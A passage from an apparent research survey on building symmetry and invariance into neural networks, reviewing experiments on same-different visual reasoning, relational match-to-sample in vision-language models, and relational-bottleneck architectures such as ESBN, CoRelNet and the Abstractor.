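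The classifier misclassified 29.5 percent of normal test pictures, about the same as a ResNet18 (30.4 percent). A search also found pictures of this kind for a ResNet152, which cannot be run backwards, though their scores were only approximately equal. All these pictures are artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how often excessive invariance causes errors in photographs.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training. The loss is low whenever the scores predict the label on the training pictures, even if the network uses only some of the evidence. If the ears are enough to separate cats from dogs, training doesn't push the network to use the body as well. Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the numbers the first one doesn't use, and trains the network to make this impossible.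 If the second classifier can't predict anything about the label from those numbers, all the information about the label must be in the scores. They prove that the scores then keep all of it even on altered pictures, provided the alteration meets certain conditions, one of which is that it doesn't make the unused numbers more informative.

Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were easier to fool with changes that altered the true label. For example, changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, and a network that ignores all changes of that size will still classify the image as a 3.

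It is difficult to list the irrelevant changes in advance, though such a list would help. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change a nuisance if an oracle, such as a human judge, gives the same answer before and after it. By this definition, deciding which changes are irrelevant requires knowing the right answers, which depend on the task, as with mirrored tissue samples and mirrored road signs. Higgins and colleagues conclude that a representation for many future tasks should keep track of changes (in this report's terms, be equivariant) and let each task discard what it does not need.

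### Exact rules for variables and programs

Some abstract changes do meet the conditions. Renaming a variable in a formula is one: λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1 are two ways to write the function that adds one. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, present a transformer M with a proof that, for every such renaming r,

M(r(x)) = r(M(x)),

so a renamed input always produces the correspondingly renamed output.

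The designer first has to decide which symbols in the vocabulary can trade names. Işık and Li consider this straightforward in logic and programming, where definite rules identify the variables. English has no such rules. "Will" and "May" can be names or verbs. Replacing "Paris" with "Oslo" changes nothing in a puzzle about train times but a great deal in a question about France.

The order of statements in a computer program is another example. The lines x = 2 and y = 4 can be swapped without changing the result, but x = 2 and y = x cannot. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, build a transformer that is exactly invariant to a group of reorderings that don't change the result. Unlike shifts, this group differs from one program to the next, so their system first builds a graph of which statements depend on which, and adjusts the attention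 between statements according to that graph.

Tracing every possible run of a program would take too long, so the graph includes all dependences that could arise. Ordinary software can compute the graph without a trained network because a programming language has exact rules for what each statement does. But Pei and colleagues note that their group does not cover every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour. For example, replacing one sorting method with another is more than a reordering.

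These examples refute the claim that invariance can be built in only for changes to images. They also support a narrower version of the argument, because in both cases the input already consists of separate symbols and a formal language determines how each symbol can be used.

Another possible reply is that changes need not be reversible. Shrinking a picture is one example, and *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022) defines equivariance for semigroups of such changes with the same equation as for groups. Similarly, if a program always replaces "large" with "big" before the text reaches the network, then "a large dog" and "a big dog" give identical results, although the original word can't be recovered. But so do "my large sister" and "my big sister", even though "big sister" can mean an older sister. The designer no longer needs to undo changes, but still needs a rule that applies to the raw input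 and never alters the right answer.

### How much structure should a designer build in?

The psychologist Gary Marcus is a prominent advocate of built-in structure. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate forms of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. He argues that systems presented as learning from a blank slate in fact depend on the first three. His main case is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human games to copy. Its designers supplied the rules, a method for searching through future moves, and convolutional layers, because many patterns of stones have about the same value anywhere on the board. They also made use of the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board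 turns or flips. They did not do so for chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

Marcus concludes that "convolution is the prior that has made the field of deep learning work". At a 2017 debate, he proposed ten further elements that AI systems might need from the start. According to Marcus, Yann LeCun, whose digit reader had built-in shared weights, answered that none of the ten had to be innate. The example of Go supports Marcus's case for building in a symmetry when the designer knows it exactly. It is weaker evidence for building in a concept such as "object", because nobody has an equally exact rule for it.

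Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, reject the idea that one must choose between structure and learning. An inductive bias is anything that favors one solution over another before the learner has seen the data, and a relational inductive bias concerns how things interact. They say that Marcus, and Lake and colleagues in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), also consider such biases essential for human-like intelligence.

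One proposal is the graph network, which receives a list of objects and the relations between them. It applies one learned function to every object and another to every relation, much as a convolution applies one filter at every position, so the order of the list makes no difference. Sharing these functions also provides more training examples. A scene with four balls, each joined to the others by springs, contains 4 × 3 = 12 examples of how one ball acts on another. Graph networks trained to predict simple physical systems also worked on systems with twice or half as many objects.

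In those experiments, the program specified the objects for the network. Battaglia and colleagues acknowledge that no single method could reliably extract separate objects from raw images or other sensory data at the time. They mention treating each patch of an image as an object, as attention does, but warn that patches may not correspond to real things. A graph network therefore solves the problem of the ten symbols, but another part of the system must solve the problem of the circles and stars.

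The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes the opposite view. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods based on human knowledge, and cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advises researchers to build only general methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and not to build in the ideas themselves, because the world's complexity is endless.

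Sutton's own account of computer vision makes an exception to his advice, because he writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to this the same month by pointing out that people designed convolutional networks specifically to deal with objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. The neural force fields described earlier also fit poorly with Sutton's advice, because the advantage of their built-in rotation symmetry grew with computing power. His advice is more convincing for objects and meanings, where a designer would have to approximate the rule by hand and the approximation could limit the network.

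Sutton's side can also reply that failing to build in an invariance does not prove that a network cannot learn it. Meeting the four conditions is one way to guarantee an invariance, but a network may learn one without meeting them. VGGT learned to match objects across viewpoints, although no rule on pixels can rotate an object in depth. Tupper and Shahriari's theorem does not rule out learning either, because it assumes that nothing in the training data distinguishes YY from YZ. That is not true of a language model trained on millions of other texts containing both letters. Such a model may judge YY correctly, but without a built-in symmetry this is not guaranteed, so only tests can show how widely it recognizes sameness.

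## Can networks judge "same" and "different" for unfamiliar shapes?

Some networks can tell almost perfectly whether shapes are the same, even when their training on the task included no shapes of that kind, although nothing in their structure guarantees this. Convolutional networks failed such tests for years, and several researchers blamed the architecture. Later experiments suggest that the training method was a large part of the cause.

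### Twenty-three puzzles

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles made of random closed outlines, or squiggles. Each puzzle divides black-and-white pictures into two categories by a hidden rule. In problem 1, every picture contains two squiggles, which are identical except for their position in one category and different in the other. A program draws new squiggles for every picture, so memorising old ones doesn't help.

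Twenty volunteers saw one picture at a time, chose a category and then learned whether they were right. They solved a problem if they gave seven correct answers in a row, and failed it if they had not done so after 35 pictures. Nineteen solved problem 1, after an average of about three pictures. Across all 23 problems, 397 of 460 attempts succeeded, after an average of about six pictures.

Fleuret and colleagues gave the same problems to a learning program that combined many simple rules, each comparing one measurement of the picture with a threshold. When the program could only count black pixels in rectangles, it misclassified 43 percent of the pictures in problem 1 after 10,000 training examples. It did much better when it could also measure edges and ripples of different lengths. The table shows its errors with all these measurements on problem 1 and on problem 21, in which the matching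 shape may also be rotated and resized.

| Training examples | Error on problem 1 (%) | Error on problem 21 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.0 | 61.0 |
| 100 | 30.4 | 48.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 50.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 49.6 |

The program probably succeeded on problem 1 because two identical patterns cancel for every ripple that puts them half a cycle apart. For example, the row (3, 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) contains the pattern (3, 1) twice, three places apart. Its alternating sum is 3 − 1 + 0 − 3 + 1 = 0, because each number and its copy have opposite signs. If the second pattern is (3, 2) instead, the sum is 1. A program that measures many ripples can therefore detect a shifted copy of an unfamiliar shape. The cancellation fails when the copy is also rotated or resized, and on problem 21 the program did no better than guessing. People also found that problem hard, and seven of the twenty failed it.

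### Why convolutional networks strained

The learning program had no convolutional layers, so its results did not show what a convolutional network could do. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine such networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 problems. Accuracy was lower on problems about sameness than on those about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. On problem 20, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other, the best network stayed close to chance after a million examples, whereas people had needed about six examples.

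The pictures also differ from problem to problem, which could explain part of the gap. Ricci and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that use the same pictures. Each picture shows two small square patterns of black and white cells on a blank background. The network had to classify the patterns as side by side or one above the other in the position task, and as identical or different in the sameness task. For each picture size and pattern size, they trained a four-layer network from ten random starting points, using 20 million pictures each time.

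The network learned the position task quickly in every run. On the sameness task, more than half of the runs never rose above chance when the pictures were wider than 60 pixels, and the successful runs were less accurate on larger pictures. A network with twice as many layers or filters had the same problem. Larger patterns did not reduce performance, even though the number of possible patterns rises from 512 for 3 by 3 cells to about 563 trillion for 7 by 7 cells, so the network can't have been memorising the patterns.

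Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network memorised arrangements. A filter can compare two regions by subtracting one from the other, but only if they are a fixed distance apart. For example, a filter that computes x[i] − x[i + 5] can compare two copies of the pattern (1, 0, 1) in a row only if they start five positions apart.

| Distance between the patterns | Row | Differences at positions 0 to 2 |
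|---|---|---|
| Five places | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Four places | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |

The patterns are identical in both rows, but the filter detects the match only in the upper one. The network needs another filter, for a distance of four, to cover the lower row. Because of convolution, it doesn't have to learn a separate filter for every absolute position, but it still has to learn one for every relative position. Two 4-pixel-wide patterns can have about 12,800 relative positions in a 60-by-60-pixel picture and about 124,600 in a 180-by-180-pixel one. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that networks had trouble with larger pictures but not with larger patterns.

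Ricci and colleagues concluded that networks probably need feedback mechanisms such as attention and perceptual grouping, which pick out one object at a time in the brain. In follow-up work, their networks had no difficulty with same-different tasks when each object had its own input channel and so arrived already separated from the others.

### Deeper networks and new kinds of shape

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) soon contradicted the claim that feedback is necessary. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, they took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network without feedback, that had already been trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained it on 28,000 more pictures per problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. They also objected to comparing people with untrained networks, since people have a lifetime of visual experience before the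 test.

But high accuracy on new squiggles does not show that a network has learned what "same" means. In another experiment in the same paper, a ResNet-50 learned to tell closed outlines from open ones with 99.95 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines.

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) applied this kind of check to sameness. They trained networks on the squiggles of problem 1 and tested them on nine other kinds of shape. They scored each network by the probability that it rates a random "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" picture, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is lenient, because a network can do well even if it calls far too many pictures "same", as long as it ranks the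 "same" pictures above the "different" ones.

| Shapes in the test | Score of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| New squiggles | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker outlines, scrambled polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured outlines, filled shapes, lines, arrows | 0.7 or lower |

The network did best on the shapes that most resembled squiggles. Filling a shape with black lowered the score, although it does not affect whether the shape matches its neighbour.

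Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on nine kinds of shape and tested them on the tenth. This improved the results, but every network still did poorly on the "lines" set, and none did well on the arrows. Each shape in the lines set is two open squares joined at a side, and in a "different" pair one shape is the mirror image of the other. In a "different" pair of arrows, the heads point the opposite way. The scrambled set, which was also hard for the ResNets, pairs a polygon with its own rearranged pieces. In all three sets, the two members of a "different" pair have much the same parts. These sets may have been hard because a network that compares the parts, instead of how they fit together, would classify such pairs as "same".

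Puebla and Bowers also trained the networks to classify whether the lower object was to the right or left of the upper one, to rule out that they could not process unfamiliar pictures. The networks did this almost perfectly on every kind of shape. After training on all ten kinds, they also did it on four new ones, but they scored poorly at judging sameness on three of the four. Their usual mistake was to classify different shapes as the same.

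Puebla and Bowers also tested networks that received the two shapes as separate images. After training on irregular polygons, these networks still scored poorly on the lines and scrambled sets, which is evidence against the idea that a network only needs the objects to be separated. Puebla and Bowers concluded that convolutional networks of the time could not learn sameness and that some symbolic machinery might be necessary. Puebla told the magazine Nautilus that "it's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves. In the same article, Funke replied that one should be very careful about claiming that convolutional networks in general cannot learn the concept.

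### Pretrained transformers

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found a standard network that passed a test of this kind without any symbolic machinery. They used four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, textured, coloured shapes, and photographs of everyday things. Each training set had 6,400 pictures, each showing two objects, and the objects in the test pictures never appeared in training.

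They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Each started from random weights, ImageNet weights, or weights from CLIP's training on 400 million captioned pictures. From random weights, both networks stayed at chance on squiggles, even when the test squiggles were of the same kind as the training ones. With CLIP's weights, both reached about 97 percent or more on new objects of the kind they had trained on. The table gives their average accuracy on the three other kinds, as the median of five training runs.

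| Objects in training | ResNet-50 (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9 | 97.8 |
| Handwritten characters | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 67.6 | 72.6 |

The transformer got its best results after training on squiggles, the plainest pictures, while training on the pictures most like its pretraining data helped little. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so the network has to compare their outlines. With coloured shapes, it can solve the training task by comparing colours alone.

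Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of objects that matched in only some features. A transformer trained from random weights on coloured shapes classified 86 percent of pairs as "same" when only their colour matched, and 15 percent when only their shape matched. When the network started with CLIP's weights, matching colour alone was rarely enough, but it still classified 89 percent of pairs as "same" when they matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After training on grey silhouettes, it did so for only 2 percent. In the original training pictures, "different" objects had always differed in colour, texture and shape together, so the network could not learn from the labels which of these mattered.

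Two "same" objects in these pictures match pixel for pixel, so a network could pass by comparing small patches. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore also tested the transformer on realistic computer images of 16 solid objects on a table, with different rotations and lighting. It was right 80 to 90 percent of the time without further training, whereas the ResNet did not generalise consistently. The transformer may do better because it can compare any two patches in its first layer, while a convolutional network has to pass information through several layers before it can compare distant regions.

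The result has limits. One of the five runs behind the 97.8 percent did much worse than the others, though the runs differed only in their random seed. The four kinds of object did not include Puebla and Bowers's lines and arrows. The network also needed far more data than infants under a year old, who can generalise sameness after fewer than ten examples, as Tartaglini and colleagues point out.

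### The same small networks, trained differently

The success of a large pretrained transformer was consistent with the view that convolution was the problem. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) tested that view in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They used small convolutional networks like those that had difficulty in 2018, with two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining, and changed only the training method. The pictures came from problem 1 and from Puebla and Bowers's nine other kinds of shape.

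After ordinary training on all ten kinds of pictures, average accuracy on new pictures of the same kinds was almost exactly 50 percent, which is chance. The two-layer network, however, reached 99 percent on scrambled shapes and 80 percent on lines, perhaps because these are the only sets made entirely of straight lines and right angles.

The other method was meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples. Gupta and colleagues used an algorithm called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML. It divides the training pictures into small groups called episodes, each with a single kind of shape. An episode has a support set of 4 to 10 labelled pictures and a query set of 3 others. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

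1. Copy the network's current weights θ.
2. Correct the copy so that it makes smaller errors on the support set.
3. Measure the corrected copy's error on the query set.
4. Adjust the original weights θ so that the same correction would have led to a smaller query error.

If S(θ) is the error on the support set and Q(θ) the error on the query set, the corrected weights are

φ = θ − α ∇S(θ),

where ∇S(θ) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step, here 0.01. Ordinary training reduces the error at θ itself. MAML reduces Q(φ), the error on pictures that played no part in the correction.

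A standard approximation shows what this adds. For a small step,

Q(φ) ≈ Q(θ) − α ∇S(θ) · ∇Q(θ).

The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If a network has only two weights and the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, −1), the sum is 6 − 1 = 5, and the correction lowers the query error by about 0.05. If the query gradient is (−2, 1) instead, the sum is −5 and the correction raises the query error by the same amount. MAML therefore favours weights at which learning from one set of pictures also helps with another. A correction based on whether the two shapes match is likely to help with other pictures, unlike one based on the angle of a particular arrow. Gupta and colleagues offer this pressure towards abstraction as a possible explanation of their results.

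The ordinary training set combined all the support and query sets from the episodes, so ordinary training and MAML used exactly the same pictures. With MAML, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten kinds. Depth still mattered, because the two-layer network stayed at chance on most kinds.

In the harder test, Gupta and colleagues trained the six-layer network with one kind of shape left out, then tested it on that kind, repeating this for each of the ten kinds. Accuracy was about 95 percent or higher for seven kinds and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, where the two shapes in a "different" pair have much the same parts. Accuracy was lowest for lines but still consistently above chance, whereas the much larger ResNets of Puebla and Bowers had failed on lines.

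The methods still differ in that a MAML network can adjust to a few labelled pictures of the new shapes before it answers, because its test episodes have the same form as its training episodes. Puebla and Bowers's networks had no such help. Those few pictures cannot explain the whole gain, because a network given ordinary training on thousands of labelled pictures of every kind still performed at chance.

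The experiment shows that the six-layer network has weights that solve the task for most unfamiliar shapes, so the earlier failures did not occur because its architecture made a solution impossible. Ordinary training failed to find those weights. The architecture may still make them hard to find, and it does not guarantee a solution, as the weaker results on lines and arrows show. With the ten symbols described earlier, by contrast, a built-in symmetry determines the answer for every pair.

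### Matching by object or by relation

A harder test, which psychologists call relational match-to-sample, is to judge whether two pairs, or two larger groups, have the same relation among their members. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave this test to vision-language models in *Matching Object or Relation?*. The model receives two sample pictures, each labelled with a made-up word such as "XXX", and must say which of two other pictures is also an XXX.

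Each sample has three objects in a row. One might show blue circles in the order small, large, small, and the other red triangles in the same order. The relational match has new objects in the same pattern, such as green squares in the order small, large, small. The object match reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. Colours and sizes can each follow one of five patterns (all the same, all different, or one of the three ways for exactly two to match), which gives 25 relations. Minegishi and colleagues built 729 trials from these relations and ran each trial twice, swapping the order of the two answers so that a bias towards answering "A" would cancel out.

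| Model | Relational choices, answering directly (%) | Relational choices after step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |

These figures measure preferences, not error rates. Nobody tells the model whether the made-up word refers to the objects or to their arrangement, so choosing the object match is not strictly a mistake. In the InternVL3 family, the 2-billion-parameter version chose the relational match 49.5 percent of the time, the 8-billion version 28.9 percent and the 38-billion version 100 percent. The 2-billion version therefore had no consistent preference, while the 8-billion version mostly matched by object, which does not make it the worst of the three.

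The number of objects in each picture also affects the choice. When Minegishi and colleagues increased it from 2 to 20, InternVL3 14B's share of relational choices rose from 10 to 83 percent, presumably because a long pattern is more conspicuous than any single object in it.

Small random changes to the colour and size of each object had the opposite effect. They leave the relation intact, since a slightly larger "small" circle is still small, but they make repeated objects less alike. Under the strongest changes, relational choices fell from about 75 to 50 percent for Gemma-4 E4B and from about 100 to 92 percent for the larger Gemma-4 26B, though some of the colours were by then ambiguous to the eye. In a separate test that changed only the sizes and kept every object within its size category, E4B's relational choices still fell from 78 to 69 percent. An exact test of "same size" would fail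 under such changes, so the models need one that tolerates small differences but not large ones.

The perfect scores in the table also depend on the kind of relation. In another test, the two samples had only the number of objects in common. For instance, the samples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, and the choices three green circles and five red squares. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number 99 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93 percent and GPT-5.4 82.5 percent. Gemma-4 26B had been almost perfect on colour and size patterns, but scored 57 percent here.

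### The relational shift in children

Minegishi and colleagues compare the difference between small and large models to the relational shift in children. According to psychologists, young children match things by appearance and become more sensitive to relations as they grow. The comparison is loose because the researchers tested separate models of different sizes and did not follow one model through training.

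Human performance is also less uniform than the account suggests. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a toy that appears to play music when certain pairs of blocks are placed on it. In one version, only identical pairs worked, and 28 of 41 Korean toddlers aged 18 to 30 months then chose a new identical pair over a new mismatched one. When only mismatched pairs worked, 25 of 50 toddlers chose correctly, the number expected by chance.

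Toddlers in the United States and China also succeed with "same". American children do worse at around age three, when they tend to match by object, and later recover. Chinese children show no such dip, and Korean three-year-olds showed no clear preference for matching by object or by relation. Carstensen and colleagues favour the explanation that children can match in both ways from an early age, and that experience, perhaps including the kinds of words they learn first, changes which way they expect to work. A three-year-old who matches by object may therefore still understand sameness.

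### Two competing processes inside the models

Something similar seems to be true of the vision-language models. Minegishi and colleagues compared a model's internal responses to the four pictures, layer by layer. In the early layers of Qwen3.5 9B, the response to the object match was more similar to the responses to the samples. About 30 percent of the way through the network, the relational match overtook it. This happened at about 45 percent in the 4-billion-parameter version and never in the 0.8-billion version.

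Similar responses do not prove that a layer affects the answer, so the researchers also tested the effect of individual attention heads. They ran Gemma-4 26B on two versions of a trial with the answers in opposite order, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Most heads had almost no effect. One head near the end of the network strongly supported the relational match, and one in the middle supported the object match. In six other models, a few heads also accounted for most of the relational effect.

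Switching off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4 26B reduced the share of relational choices from 100 to 50 percent across 60 answers. It also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, more than switching off three random heads did, so these heads are useful beyond the simple shapes in the test.

When Minegishi and colleagues asked the altered model to reason step by step, it again chose the relational match every time. This reasoning must reach the answer in another way, and they have not identified which parts of the network it uses.

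## Can an architecture be made to ignore which objects or symbols it is given?

A designer can make part of a network ignore which objects it is given by passing that part only comparisons between the objects. Networks of this kind have learned a rule from five shapes and applied it to 95 new ones. They need a scene that is already divided into objects and an encoder that represents matching objects alike. With symbols, such as the words of a small command language, replacing one symbol with another follows an exact rule, so a designer can build in the invariance much as for shifts.

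### Comparisons in place of objects

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call this restriction a relational bottleneck. An encoder turns each object x into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the later layers receive only

R = {r(x_i, x_j)}, for all pairs of objects i and j.

The comparison r is usually an inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

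| Pair | First vector | Second vector | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 |
| Two keys | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| A cup and a shoe | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |
| A key and a leaf | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Replacing two cups with two keys leaves the result at 1. A layer that receives only this number can learn that 1 means "same", but it cannot learn anything about cups.

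The exact guarantee is narrower than the table suggests. Inner products stay the same when a single rotation or reflection Q acts on all the vectors, because (Qx) · (Qy) = x · y. If each object's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, any renaming is a change of this kind, as with the ten symbols described earlier. An encoder that works from pictures offers no such guarantee. It may give a cup and a mug an inner product of 0.9 and a cup and a shoe 0.1, and the later layers receive that difference. Inner products also depend on the lengths of the vectors. The inner product of (3, 0) and (2, 0) is 6, while that of (2, 0) with itself is 4, so two different objects can score higher than two identical ones.

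### A memory with two columns

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN. It receives one picture at a time, each with a single object. One column of its memory stores the encoder's vectors for the pictures. The other stores vectors written by a controller, a small recurrent network that produces the final answer. For each new picture, the ESBN goes through these steps:

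1. The encoder turns the picture into a vector.
2. The memory compares this vector with all the stored picture vectors by inner products.
3. The memory returns a weighted average of the controller's own earlier vectors, in which the best matches count most, and a measure of how good the match was.
4. The controller uses this result in its next step.

The controller never receives a picture vector. In the sequence cup, key, cup, the third picture matches the first, so the controller gets back mainly the vector it wrote at the first step. The same happens with shoe, leaf, shoe.

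The tests used 100 characters from various scripts, most of them absent from training. The four tasks were same-different, relational match-to-sample, and two that used rows of three characters. In "distribution of three", the second row contains the same characters as the first in some order, and the network has to choose the missing one. In "identity rules", the second row has to follow the first row's pattern, such as ABA.

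| Task | Unseen characters | ESBN (%) | Transformer (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 98 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 50 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 95 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 50 |
| Distribution of three | 95 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 25 |
| Identity rules | 95 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 25 |

For the first row of the table, the whole training set consisted of four examples made from two characters.

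Both networks in the table also normalise the picture vectors within each problem. At each position in the vectors, they subtract the mean over the problem's pictures and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, the ESBN stayed at 50 percent on same-different, even with familiar characters. Webb and colleagues say more tuning might have helped.

When there are only two pictures, the normalisation step already does much of the comparing. If a number is 3 for one picture and 7 for the other, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If the number is 3 for both, the normalised values are both 0. Two identical pictures therefore turn into zeros, whatever they show. This may be why the transformer, which has no bottleneck, also scored 100 percent on same-different with 95 unseen characters when it had this step, and 74 percent without it.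 The tasks with rows of three are better evidence for the two-column memory, because normalisation alone was not enough for the transformer to do well on them.

### A table of similarities

Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, removed the memory and the controller. Their CoRelNet computes the inner products of all pairs of objects, rescales each row of the resulting table and passes the table to a simple network. If different objects have vectors at right angles and every vector has length 1, then cup, key, cup and shoe, leaf, shoe both give the rows

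(1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

CoRelNet generalised to unseen characters better than the ESBN overall, even when its encoder kept its random starting weights. An untrained encoder was enough because it almost always gives two different pictures different vectors. Passing on the object vectors along with the table made generalisation worse, and so did giving the two sides of the inner product separate learned weights. Training could have restored the original comparison by making these weights equal, but it did not. As with the adjustable blur in convolutional networks, training was not guaranteed to find a symmetry that the designer could impose directly.

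Kerg and colleagues also tested CoRelNet on grids of coloured shapes. When the task was to judge whether two rows followed the same pattern, CoRelNet was right 97.7 percent of the time on unseen shapes, and a transformer was right 50.3 percent of the time. Another task had four possible answers, depending on whether two objects matched in colour, shape, both or neither. CoRelNet scored 47.2 percent on that task, and the transformer scored 89.1 percent.

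A single inner product is poorly suited to that task. If colour and shape each add 1 to the score when they match, a pair that matches only in colour gets the same score as a pair that matches only in shape. An encoder could learn to weight the two features differently, but the design doesn't force it to.

Irrelevant features cause a related problem. When each shape had a coloured background that didn't matter for the task, the random encoder did badly, and a trained one often needed strong extra constraints. The bottleneck hides the objects from the later layers, but what counts as "same" still depends on the encoder.

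### Attention without the objects

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, brought the bottleneck into transformers. Ordinary attention computes a new vector for object i as

Σ R_ij v(x_j), summed over all objects j,

where R_ij measures how well objects i and j match and v(x_j) carries the content of object j. The Abstractor replaces the content with a symbol s_j:

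A_i = Σ R_ij s_j.

In the simplest version, s_j encodes only the position of object j in the list. For the pattern ABA, with a weight of ½ on each match, A₁ is ½ s₁ + ½ s₃ whether the repeated object is a cup or a shoe.

The Abstractor has separate weights for the two sides of each comparison, so it can represent relations such as "larger than". In one test, 64 random vectors had a fixed order, and the network had to predict which of two came first. It trained on half of the 4,096 ordered pairs and learned to order the others. The standard CoRelNet failed completely, because x · y always equals y · x. The test used new pairs of familiar objects, so it does not show that the Abstractor can handle unseen objects. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) provided that evidence a year later in *Slot Abstractors*. They gave the two sides of the comparison the same initial weights and let them diverge during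 training. This choice fits Kerg and colleagues' finding that symmetric comparisons carry over best to new objects.

Some relations involve more than two objects. In the card game Set, three cards form a set if each feature, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. In *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2023) describe a network that compares a learned filter with groups of objects in the similarity table, much as a convolution compares a filter with patches of an image. In their experiments, only this network generalised well on Set.

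Many tasks also need the objects themselves. To solve 5z + 2 = 9, a network has to know the numbers as well as how they relate. For such problems, Altabaa and colleagues added a second path that bypasses the bottleneck. The combined network was more accurate than a transformer on all five kinds of mathematics problem they tested. But because the second path carries the object vectors, the architecture no longer guarantees that the answer is independent of them.

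### Dividing the scene into objects

The ESBN and CoRelNet had received each character in a separate picture. Puebla and Bowers (2023) tested less convenient conditions in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*. They trained the ESBN, four other models designed for objects or relations, and a ResNet-50 on the squiggles of problem 1, then tested them on 14 sets of images, including the lines and arrows on which convolutional networks had failed before. The ESBN stayed at chance on all 14 sets. It could learn the task only when each shape was exactly centred in its own picture.

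A likely reason is that the ESBN's encoder is not shift-invariant. It has three convolutional layers with a stride of 2, followed by fully connected layers, so the same squiggle in two places can produce two different vectors whose inner product no longer indicates a match. If so, the relational bottleneck fails because of sensitivity to position, a low-level problem that convolution was supposed to solve.

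Three of the other designs tended to do better than the ResNet on the image sets that were hardest for it. None did well on all 14 sets, though Puebla and Bowers would expect a network to do so if it had learned "same" in the abstract.

One of those designs was slot attention, which learns to divide a picture into objects without labels. It starts with a fixed number of vectors called slots. The network divides each location in the picture among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so if one slot gets 0.9 of a location, the others split the remaining 0.1. It then updates each slot using an average of the picture's features, weighted by that slot's shares, and repeats both steps a few times. During training, the network learns to rebuild the picture from the slots, which encourages each slot to cover one object.

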